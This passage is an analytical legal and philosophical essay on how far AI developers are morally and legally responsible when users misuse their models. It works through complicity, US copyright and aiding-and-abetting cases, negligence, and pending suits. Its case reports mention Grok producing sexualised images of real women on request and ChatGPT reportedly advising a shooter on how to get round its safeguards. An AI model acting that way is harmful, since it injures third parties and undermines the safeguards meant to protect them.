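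*Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine* describes a hypothetical company whose managers each do a little to stop information from flowing between its parts, hoping to protect the company from legal trouble. Each believes that only the other managers' actions matter, so none of them thinks he is helping to bring about a fraud. An AI company could carelessly release a model in the same way. A tester might soften the summary of her results, a lawyer might advise against circulating it, and a manager might not ask to see it.

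A small share of a large harm can still be a large harm. Suppose that 300 people worked on a release, and a filter that none of them added would have prevented fakes of 3,000 people. Divided equally, that is ten victims for each person who worked on the release, which is still a serious harm. Equal shares are only a rough measure, since an engineer who asked for the filter is less to blame than the manager who refused it.

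Kutz doesn't need this sum, because he thinks the size of a person's share has no bearing on whether she is accountable. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, he expects a Dresden airman whose own bombs made no difference to feel regret, examine himself and perhaps actively support peace with Germany. We would think badly of an airman who said he didn't care because he hadn't changed the number of dead. Kutz's standard seems reasonable for a junior engineer too, and it is much less than full blame.

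One proposed solution is to hold the organisation responsible. Gardner accepts that a group can be the principal and its members accomplices, and this suits a company that trains, releases and sells its own model. The company holds all the knowledge that its employees have only in part, and it can pay compensation and change how it approves releases. If the tester knew about the fakes and the manager did not, the company can still be at fault for having no procedure to inform him.

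But the company's responsibility should not replace that of its members. A company acts only through people, and a manager who knew the blame would stop at the company would have less reason to ask for the test results. Stanbury and colleagues argue that even a minor contributor, such as a doctor in a clinic that pushes unproven treatments, should at least respond meaningfully, by challenging the practice, reducing her part in it or openly explaining that part while raising her concerns. An engineer could do the same before a release, when her objection might still change something.

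The proposal works less well when several organisations share the work. Reed and colleagues write that nobody controls the whole AI supply chain, and that putting the entire burden on one party would not match where moral responsibility lies. Firms often keep what they know about a risk to themselves, and some risks appear only when one firm's technology interacts with another's. Reed and colleagues would keep regulated businesses that use AI primarily responsible, but would also hold their suppliers responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

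Open-weight image models often involve four parties: a university that publishes a method, a company that releases a model, a hobbyist who fine-tunes it to draw one particular woman, and a website that hosts the result. No organisation includes all four, so each has to answer for its own decisions. The hobbyist chose the woman, and because he works alone, he has no organisation to share the blame with.

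## Contributory liability for general-purpose tools

Philosophers can assign a company a small share of the blame for what a user does with its product, but a court must first decide whether the company is liable at all. American lawyers distinguish *direct* liability, for one's own unlawful act, from *contributory* liability, for helping or encouraging someone else's unlawful act. When the help consists of supplying a tool, judges repeatedly consider whether the supplier intended people to break the law with it. Many of the leading cases concern patents and copyright, because a rights holder can sue one toolmaker far more easily than a million of its customers.

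### The staple-article rule

In *Wallace v. Holmes* (1871), an early American case, the patent covered an oil lamp's burner combined with a glass chimney. A rival firm sold the burner alone, leaving customers to buy a chimney elsewhere. Because the burner was useless without a chimney, the court could infer that the firm meant its customers to complete the patented lamp. The court could not have inferred this about a glassmaker whose chimneys fitted many kinds of lamp.

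Congress wrote this distinction into the Patent Act of 1952. Someone who sells a material part of a patented invention is liable if he knows it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. He is not liable for selling a *staple article*, an ordinary product "suitable for substantial noninfringing use". A separate provision covers anyone who "actively induces" infringement, so the glassmaker could still be liable if he urged customers to build the patented lamp.

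*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes a 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a person is liable for inducing patent infringement only if he knows that the acts he encourages infringe a patent. Wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge if he thinks there is a high probability of wrongdoing and deliberately avoids confirming it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

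### The video recorder and the file-sharing program

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some owners used it to copy the studios' programmes from television. The studios wanted damages and a ban on selling the machine, and asked for nothing from its owners. The Copyright Act, unlike the Patent Act, does not expressly make anyone liable for other people's infringement, so the Supreme Court borrowed patent law's staple-article rule in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984). Under the Court's version, a company may sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if it knows that some buyers will infringe.

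The Betamax had lawful uses. Most owners recorded a programme to watch it once at a more convenient time, which the Court considered fair use, and some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues, did not object. Sony's only contact with its customers was at the sale. The Court also reasoned that if the seller of a general product were liable for its misuse, the rights holder could effectively control whether anyone may buy it, including people who want it for lawful purposes. The decision was close. Ochoa reports that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, and that Sandra Day O'Connor then changed sides.

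Grokster and StreamCast later gave away programs that people used to copy files from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. Lower courts cleared both firms because the programs had lawful uses and the firms did not know about particular acts of copying. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005), explaining that the Sony rule limits only what judges may infer from the product itself. Judges may presume that a seller intended infringement if the product is "good for nothing else", but not if it has substantial lawful uses. Other evidence can still prove intent, and anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement.

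The Court found plenty of such evidence. Both firms had pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after a court injunction. They had built no filters, and their advertising income rose as more people used their programs. The Court added that neither knowledge of infringement nor a lack of filters would be enough for liability on its own, because it did not want to discourage technologies with both lawful and unlawful uses. It declined to decide how much lawful use counts as "substantial", though the film companies had argued that 10% was too little.

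### Terrorists and gun traffickers

Copyright law is little help to a bank with hacked accounts or a woman shown in a faked picture. To treat the toolmaker as an accomplice, they would have to rely on *aiding and abetting*, an older and broader doctrine in both criminal and civil law.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism law that covers people who knowingly give terrorists substantial help. They said that the companies knew the group was recruiting on their platforms, did too little to remove it, and recommended its videos to people likely to watch them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, finding that the allegations did not show that the companies had "consciously, voluntarily, and culpably" participated in the attack so as to help it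 succeed. The recommendation software treated the group's videos like anyone else's, and the relatives did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court required more evidence of a guilty state of mind when the link between the help and the crime was weaker. Otherwise, it reasoned, phone and email companies could also be liable for what criminals do with their services.

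Two years later the Court ruled on a similar claim by Mexico against seven American gun manufacturers. According to the Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico's basic theory was that the manufacturers had failed to use "reasonable care" to keep guns from traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. An American statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over other people's misuse of their guns, unless the maker has itself knowingly broken a law on selling them. Mexico therefore had to argue that the manufacturers were accomplices to dealers' illegal sales. The justices unanimously found this implausible because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and had instead accused them of supplying the whole trade while knowing that some dealers were breaking the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S.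 Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's statement that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law.

A supplier who deals with one obviously suspicious customer faces more legal risk. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need and had encouraged large orders with discounts. An AI company that kept serving an account it had identified as a hacking group's, and offered to sell it more access, would be closer to the drug company than to Twitter.

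### Cox and the billion-dollar verdict

In copyright, the Supreme Court has now gone further. Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of customers. In 2013 and 2014 record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices saying that its subscribers were sharing music illegally, and identified each connection by its internet address. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with warnings and ended with closing the account. In those two years it closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each work.

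The appeals court threw out the damages and cleared Cox of *vicarious* liability, which applies when someone has the power to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Cox had not profited directly, because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. But the court upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox, to avoid losing revenue, kept serving subscribers it believed would infringe again. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held people liable for contributing materially to an infringement they knew about.

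On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge" that some people will infringe with it. The company must have intended the infringement, which a copyright owner can show in only two ways. It may have *induced* infringement by encouraging it through specific acts. Or its service may be *tailored* to infringement, meaning it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had not promoted its service for piracy, its warnings discouraged piracy, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

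Thomas focused mostly on who should make the rules. When Congress wants to make people liable for what others do, he wrote, it ordinarily says so, and the Copyright Act does not. The Court would not go beyond the two forms of liability it had already recognised, which match those in the Patent Act. The record companies pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects service providers from liability if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. They argued that this protection would be pointless if providers were not liable in the first place. Thomas replied that the law creates defences but no liability.

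Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She argued that the earlier cases had left room for other kinds of liability, including aiding and abetting, and that the majority had closed it off "without any meaningful explanation". In her view, internet providers would now face no realistic risk of liability whatever they knew about their users, which made the 1998 law's protection obsolete. She would have asked whether Cox intended to help particular infringers, and would sometimes have inferred that intent from near-certain knowledge of what they would do. But Cox lacked that knowledge, because the notices identified the household, university or hospital that had the connection, not the person using it.

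Her test would matter more for AI than it did for Cox. A company that runs a chatbot can usually see which account sent a request and what the request was, so it may know what Cox could not. Ochoa criticises the majority because Sony had no further involvement with its customers after selling them a recorder, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship that it can end when it learns what a customer is doing. He would have followed Sotomayor, although he thinks losing internet access is too harsh a penalty for alleged infringement.

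### Generality as a defence

The law firm Arnold & Porter compares general AI tools to internet access and the video recorder in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026). In its view, a developer that does not market, design or steer its model towards infringement should not be liable as a contributor merely because it knows that some users infringe.

In December 2025 a federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, let a claim against OpenAI over infringement by ChatGPT's users go ahead. The test then, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025), was whether OpenAI knew or should have known about the infringement. After Cox, the New York Times, the Daily News and the publisher Ziff Davis gave up their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to its users' infringement. ChatGPT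 Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims in August 2026 and refused to let them add new contributory claims against Microsoft.

The moral argument about general-purpose models holds that their makers lose the basic researcher's excuse because the models are ready for any use, including harmful ones. In court, however, this breadth is the makers' best defence. If a company sold a model that could draw only Disney characters, it would probably be liable for what its customers drew. If the model could also draw wedding invitations and wiring diagrams, the company probably would not be liable, even if its customers made more pictures of Disney characters than users of the first model did.

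The staple-article rule has two rationales, and neither concerns whether the seller was careful. When a tool has many lawful uses, it is harder to infer that the seller wanted the unlawful one, and more innocent people would lose the tool if the seller had to withdraw it. A manager who sees an image model produce sexual pictures of real people and releases it without a filter does not thereby intend anyone to make them. He may be seriously to blame without being an accomplice under American law, though a victim might sue the company for negligence.

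The concern for innocent users is also weaker for a hosted model than it was for the Betamax. The studios wanted to stop Sony from selling the recorder to anyone, but a company that runs an image service can refuse one request and grant the next. Holding it liable for requests it should have refused would therefore burden other users much less, though filters would still block some lawful requests.

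*Cox* applies only to copyright, but the aiding-and-abetting cases give developers similar protection against other claims. The man with the photograph would be one user among millions, and the company would know about him only in the general way that gun makers know about traffickers. The Grok case is harder because xAI could see within days that people were publicly asking Grok to undress women, and Grok continued to do it. A victim could argue that by then the company was consciously taking part. xAI could reply, as the platforms did in *Taamneh*, that its software treated every request alike, but that reply is weaker for xAI because Grok makes the pictures, while the platforms' software recommended content.

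### Marketing and tailoring

The maker of a general-purpose model loses this protection if it promotes unlawful use. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, advertised its image and video generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the studios' allegation that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making clips such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. In May 2026 a federal judge in California let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed with their claim that this advertising had induced infringement. Hailuo AI can also make lawful videos, but that doesn't matter when the advertising is the evidence of intent.

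The encouragement has to be deliberate. In *Hikma v. Amarin*, a June 2026 patent case, doctors could prescribe a generic drug for an unpatented use or a patented one. The drug's maker had left the patented use off the label but had called the product "generic Vascepa", after the brand-name drug. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026) reports that the justices unanimously found this insufficient to show inducement, because truthful statements that could lead doctors to infringe are not steps designed to encourage infringement. If courts treat AI advertising the same way, a developer could truthfully promote its model's lifelike portraits without inducing sexual fakes. That defence would not be available to a "nudify" app that invites customers to undress women they know.

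Whether a tool is tailored to unlawful use depends on what counts as the tool. Nvidia distributes a toolkit for building language models, and a group of authors alleged that it included scripts that only downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. Nvidia compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge looked at the scripts instead, and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. By the same reasoning, a court could clear the developer of an open image model and still hold a hobbyist liable for fine-tuning it to produce sexual images of a particular real woman.

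Even the "nudify" app might pass the tailoring test, because a few customers may use it on photographs of themselves and the Supreme Court has never said how many lawful uses are enough. A plaintiff would probably do better to rely on the app's advertising.

Some judges may also read the Cox decision narrowly. A photographer said he had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and it had done nothing. A California judge let his claim go ahead, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, under which knowing about infringement and failing to stop it does not prove intent. The judges in the Twitter, Nvidia and MiniMax cases were deciding only whether claims could proceed, and they assumed that plaintiffs' allegations were true.

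Even on the photographer's reading, developers would have little reason to adopt more than modest safeguards. Cox's warnings counted in its favour although it closed only 32 accounts, so an AI company could cite modest safeguards as evidence that it did not want users to infringe. Improving them would give it little further protection against a contributory claim.

### When the service makes the unlawful thing

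All these defences apply to claims of helping someone else infringe. Direct copyright liability requires neither knowledge nor intent, so a company that makes the infringing copy itself cannot use lack of intent as a defence.

The Betamax copied a film that a broadcaster had already sent to the customer's home, whereas a user of MiniMax's Hailuo AI can ask for a picture of Darth Vader without having one to copy. The studios' complaint, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), says that MiniMax itself "generates and displays" the picture. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) adds that the studios say the results often contain costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the user never specified. The judge found the claims of direct infringement and inducement plausible. According to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*, the studios allege that another image company, Midjourney, produces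 protected characters even in response to brief prompts that do not identify them.

The companies can answer that the person who asks for a picture makes it. In 2008 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Cablevision, a cable company whose customers recorded programmes on its computers instead of on a machine at home. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. But Cablevision's customers got the exact programme they chose. A person who types five words into an image generator gets a picture whose details come mostly from the model, so it is harder to say that he made all of it.

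Hosted services are the most exposed to direct claims. Someone who downloads an open-weight model generates pictures on their own computer, so the developer is at most a contributor to those pictures, and Cox protects it. A researcher who only published the method is even further from making anything unlawful. A company can therefore reduce its liability for what users make by releasing the model's weights, but it then loses the ability to stop them. It would still be liable for any unlawful copying during training.

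Copyright owners can also claim vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not consider in Cox. In July 2026 Midjourney asked a court to reject the studios' contributory claims. The studios replied that the motion ignored their vicarious claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). A company that hosts a model can supervise its users by refusing requests. Direct profit is harder to prove, because subscribers on a fixed price pay no more when they infringe. The studios' best evidence may be the pictures of their characters that they allege Midjourney displays to attract customers. In Cox, by contrast, nobody showed that people chose the service in order to pirate music.

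### A lower standard in Australia

American courts do not require intent for some kinds of contributory liability. In trademark law, a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to use Cox to challenge that rule.

Australia has a comparable standard for copyright, which its High Court applied to a general-purpose copying machine nine years before the Betamax decision. The University of New South Wales had put photocopiers in its library, and a graduate used one to copy a story by the writer Frank Moorhouse. The university had not encouraged the copying, but it had reason to suspect that people would use the machines to infringe, and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this, such as putting adequate notices on them. In 1975 the court held that the university had *authorised* the infringement and was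 therefore liable, even though the photocopiers had many lawful uses.

Australia's Copyright Act requires courts to consider how much power the defendant had to prevent the infringement, what relationship it had with the infringer, and whether it took reasonable steps. In 2012 the High Court applied these factors to iiNet, an internet provider that had received notices like those Cox received and had not acted on them. iiNet won largely because it could not stop the copying without cutting off a customer's whole internet connection. A company that runs an image service can refuse to generate an infringing image, so that reasoning would not protect it, even if its model had many lawful uses.

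## Negligence and product liability for misuse by others

Even if a company isn't an accomplice to making a fake sexual picture, the woman in it could sue the company for negligence without having to prove intent.

She would have to prove that the company owed her a *duty* to take reasonable care, that it *breached* the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach *caused* her harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

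Courts excuse most of a harm's many but-for causes by looking at foreseeability in negligence and mainly at intent in contributory liability. In negligence, judges consider what a reasonable person would have foreseen when they decide whether a company had a duty, how careful it had to be, and whether the harm was too remote from its mistake. It is normally enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm.

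In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if the precaution they left out would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a company expects 1,000 fakes a year, each doing $50,000 of harm, and a filter would prevent 600 of them. The filter would cost $2 million a year, including the cost to users whose lawful requests it blocks, and prevent $30 million of harm, so under this formula the company would be negligent to leave it out. A small service that expected five fakes would prevent only $150,000 of harm with the same filter, and could reasonably do without it. Courts rarely do this calculation, and nobody can put an exact dollar value on humiliation.

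Each victim must also prove that the filter would probably have stopped her own fake. If it would have stopped 600 of 1,000 fakes, and there is no other evidence about individual cases, each victim's chance is 60%, so all 1,000 could win. If it would have stopped only 400, each victim's chance is 40% and all 1,000 could lose, even though the company's carelessness harmed 400 of them. Evidence about a particular request can change these odds, and a company that hosts its model usually has that evidence.

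Duty is often the hardest element to prove, because people generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from criminals. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. New York's highest court found no duty, partly because the guns had passed through wholesalers, dealers and often thieves, and partly because an enormous number of people could have brought the same claim. The developer of a hosted model can make the second argument, since it too has a vast number of possible victims, but not the first, because it deals with the wrongdoer directly.

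### When the crime is the risk

A company may also argue that the user's crime was a *superseding cause*, which ends the company's liability much as a free and informed choice does under Hart and Honoré's rule. American courts make an exception when the earlier conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute, includes this exception. Without it, a company that neglected a precaution against a crime could use that crime to escape liability.

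In 1959 Sarah Kline moved into an apartment building in Washington where staff watched the entrances. By 1966 the landlord had let most of that protection lapse, although criminals had been robbing and assaulting tenants in the hallways, and an intruder attacked and robbed her outside her door. In 1970 a federal appeals court held the landlord liable because he knew about the earlier attacks and only he could guard the shared hallways. A company that runs an AI service has about as much control over it as the landlord had over the building. But Kline was his tenant, while a woman shown in a fake picture made with the service may never have dealt with the company.

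The exception covers only the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a claim against a garage that had left a car unlocked with its keys inside. A teenager stole the car and crashed it, and his passenger suffered a severe brain injury. The court accepted that the garage could have foreseen a theft, but found too little evidence that it should have foreseen an injury to someone in the stolen car. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model helps people write fraudulent emails has not necessarily foreseen a shooting.

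### When a working product is defective

Under product liability, a victim can win without proving that the company was careless, as long as the product was defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked neck on a bottle. A *design defect* is usually a danger that the maker could have reduced with a reasonable alternative design. A *warning defect* is a failure to tell people about a risk that is not obvious. In California, a plaintiff can also prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

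A product can be defective without malfunctioning. Since a 1968 decision against General Motors, most American courts have required car makers to make crashes survivable, even though crashing is not a car's intended use. But when a criminal shoots someone, courts have mostly refused to call the gun defective, because it worked as designed. The maker of an image model could argue that its model also worked as designed when it generated the image that the man with the photograph asked for.

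The argument that no reasonable alternative design exists is weaker for a hosted model than for a gun or a kitchen knife. Nobody knows how to make a knife that cuts vegetables but not people, while an image service can block requests to undress real people and still draw almost everything else. For an open-weight model, a victim would have to show that some safeguard would have lasted long enough to make a difference, since users can remove refusals.

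Courts used to disagree about whether software was a product. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that chatbots are now being treated as products, not as speech. They also think AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because a chatbot produces the content itself.

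### The shooting suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton (2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

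Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit, arguing that it could not have foreseen the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit. As of 6 December 2026, no ruling had appeared on whether these claims can go ahead.

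An older California case helps the plaintiffs on free speech. In the early 1970s, a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the state's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station. The court reasoned that the station could have foreseen that young listeners would race, and that free speech did not excuse an injury just because words had caused it. But the station had urged listeners to hurry, and OpenAI's lawyers can say that the company did not urge anyone to shoot.

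The duty to warn comes mainly from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified. The campus police questioned the patient and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Four years later the same court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then killed one. So even the best-known American duty to warn normally requires something close to foreseeing harm to a particular person. OpenAI can also argue that it is not its users' therapist.

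OpenAI had more warning in the second group of suits. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, describes a Wall Street Journal report that the company considered telling the police about her conversations, which included graphic descriptions of mass violence, but decided against it after an internal debate. After the ban, she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

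Families filed seven suits in April, and surviving teachers and students filed 30 more in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police, and that it aided and abetted the attack by giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement". British Columbia's government is also suing. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the province's premier, David Eby, calls it disgraceful that OpenAI walked away from mediation.

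OpenAI has so far mainly argued that the suits belong in British Columbia's courts. In September it asked the federal court in California to dismiss them because they involve the province's police, mental health services, gun laws and schools. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that the province's interest far outweighs California's interest in regulating companies based in the state. No decision on those motions had appeared by 6 December, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports her comment that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself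 as a minor struggling with her mental health.

Her comment matters because the suits contain two different accusations. One is that OpenAI failed to act, but people have a duty to prevent a stranger's crime only in special circumstances. The other concerns what ChatGPT itself did. Mother Jones magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards. If the conversations confirm this, the plaintiffs won't need to rely only on a duty to warn.

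The ban gives both sides an argument. The plaintiffs can say that OpenAI closed the account because it feared violence, so violence cannot be a superseding cause. They can add that anyone could have predicted a banned user would sign up again. OpenAI can say that the ban was a reasonable precaution and that the plaintiffs cannot show the police would have stopped an attack eight months later. Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, but his apology does not prove that the law required OpenAI to do so.

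A company that had never looked at its users' conversations would have known nothing about this one. VandeHei and Allen identify a similar problem with public warnings, since the companies that warn most honestly about their products create the most evidence that they foresaw the danger. They expect companies' lawyers to press for less candour. Hand's formula limits the incentive to avoid knowing, because a company can also be negligent for failing to look. But proving that a company should have known about a danger is harder than producing a message in which an employee describes it.

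### Grok and the attorneys general

On 2 January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day, according to her lawsuit, she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued xAI on 23 January on behalf of everyone whom Grok had shown in a sexualised image without their consent. The suit makes eleven claims, including negligence, product liability, public nuisance and defamation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*.

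The court has ruled only on procedure. In July it let the women suing remain anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in September the court refused xAI's request to pause the case or move it to Texas. In Britain the Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a High Court claim against xAI that raises the same question about a developer's liability for images its users request.

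If the American case reaches the merits, xAI will find the superseding-cause defence difficult. The women say that a safer design would have refused requests for sexual pictures of real people, and those requests are exactly the risk that a refusal would guard against. xAI's employees could also see the misuse happening in public. The women have a stronger causation argument than the Tumbler Ridge families, because a refusal would have stopped Grok from making the picture, while a call to the police might have changed nothing.

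State attorneys general have taken another route. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and eight more states sued the company on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A federal judge returned Florida's consumer-protection case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

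When a state sues OpenAI for deception, it accuses the company itself of wrongdoing in how it advertised the product. The state does not have to show that OpenAI could foresee a particular user's crime, so the superseding-cause defence matters much less. A company could avoid some of this liability by describing its product more honestly, without making it any safer.

### How far back the claims reach

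In all these suits, the defendant trained the model and also ran the service. Another Grok case includes a claim against a model developer over an app that it did not run. In March 2026, three young people from Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images of them as minors. In July, their lawyers added two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the open-weight Stable Diffusion image models. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* quotes the new allegation that the app on the offender's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools".

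Lieff Cabraser, the law firm representing the plaintiffs, alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain abuse images. It also alleges that a later version with stronger safeguards was less popular, so the company removed them from the next version. No court appears to have tested these allegations. The second could matter most, because it describes a choice the company made before release, when it still had full control. If it is true, Stability AI had already built the reasonable alternative design.

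American law treats the supplier of a part differently from the maker of the finished product. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in building it into a product and so helped make that product defective. The claim against Stability AI is closer to a claim that the part was defective. The second ground came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with the company's chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against Google continue because the mother alleged that Google had helped build its model into the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true. The case also concerned harm to the chatbot's user, not a user's crime against someone else.

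Nobody appears to have sued a researcher for publishing a method. Such a claim would face a further obstacle, because American courts do not treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product. This distinction between published knowledge and working software long predates general-purpose models.

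Authors are not completely safe from liability. In 1997 another appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. A researcher who published a paper on image generation would not concede that. A victim relying on negligence alone would have to show that the researcher owed her a duty, even though other people had gathered the data, trained the model and released it. *Hamilton v. Beretta* suggests that an American court would find no such duty.

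### Proposals to change the rules

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI at the White House, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to meet a body's standards would be protected from tort liability (being sued for wrongs such as negligence) when customers misused its models. The developer could lose its certificate if it broke the standards, and the body could lose its licence if it failed to enforce them.

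The attraction is that developers would know the rules in advance, instead of learning years later what a jury considers reasonable. The main objection is that victims would bear the losses. If OpenAI had held such a certificate, the Tumbler Ridge families might have had no claim for negligence, even if its staff had made a bad mistake. Certifying bodies would also have a reason to be lenient, because they would compete for developers' business. The scheme therefore depends on governments being willing to close lax certifiers.

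In September 2026 several American senators from both parties called for the opposite. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they wanted makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Criminal liability is the more radical part, because a criminal court normally requires a guilty state of mind and can send someone to prison. Applying it to careless developers would go well beyond what the shooting suits demand.

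The economist Joshua Gans modelled how much liability would be best in *Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (October 2026). In the model, AI companies sell the same service to ordinary users, attackers and defenders, and liability raises the price for all of them. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), when the target is defending itself, a higher price saves resources because both sides do less, without changing how often attacks succeed. But a higher price also drives away productive users, and compensating victims gives them less reason to defend themselves.

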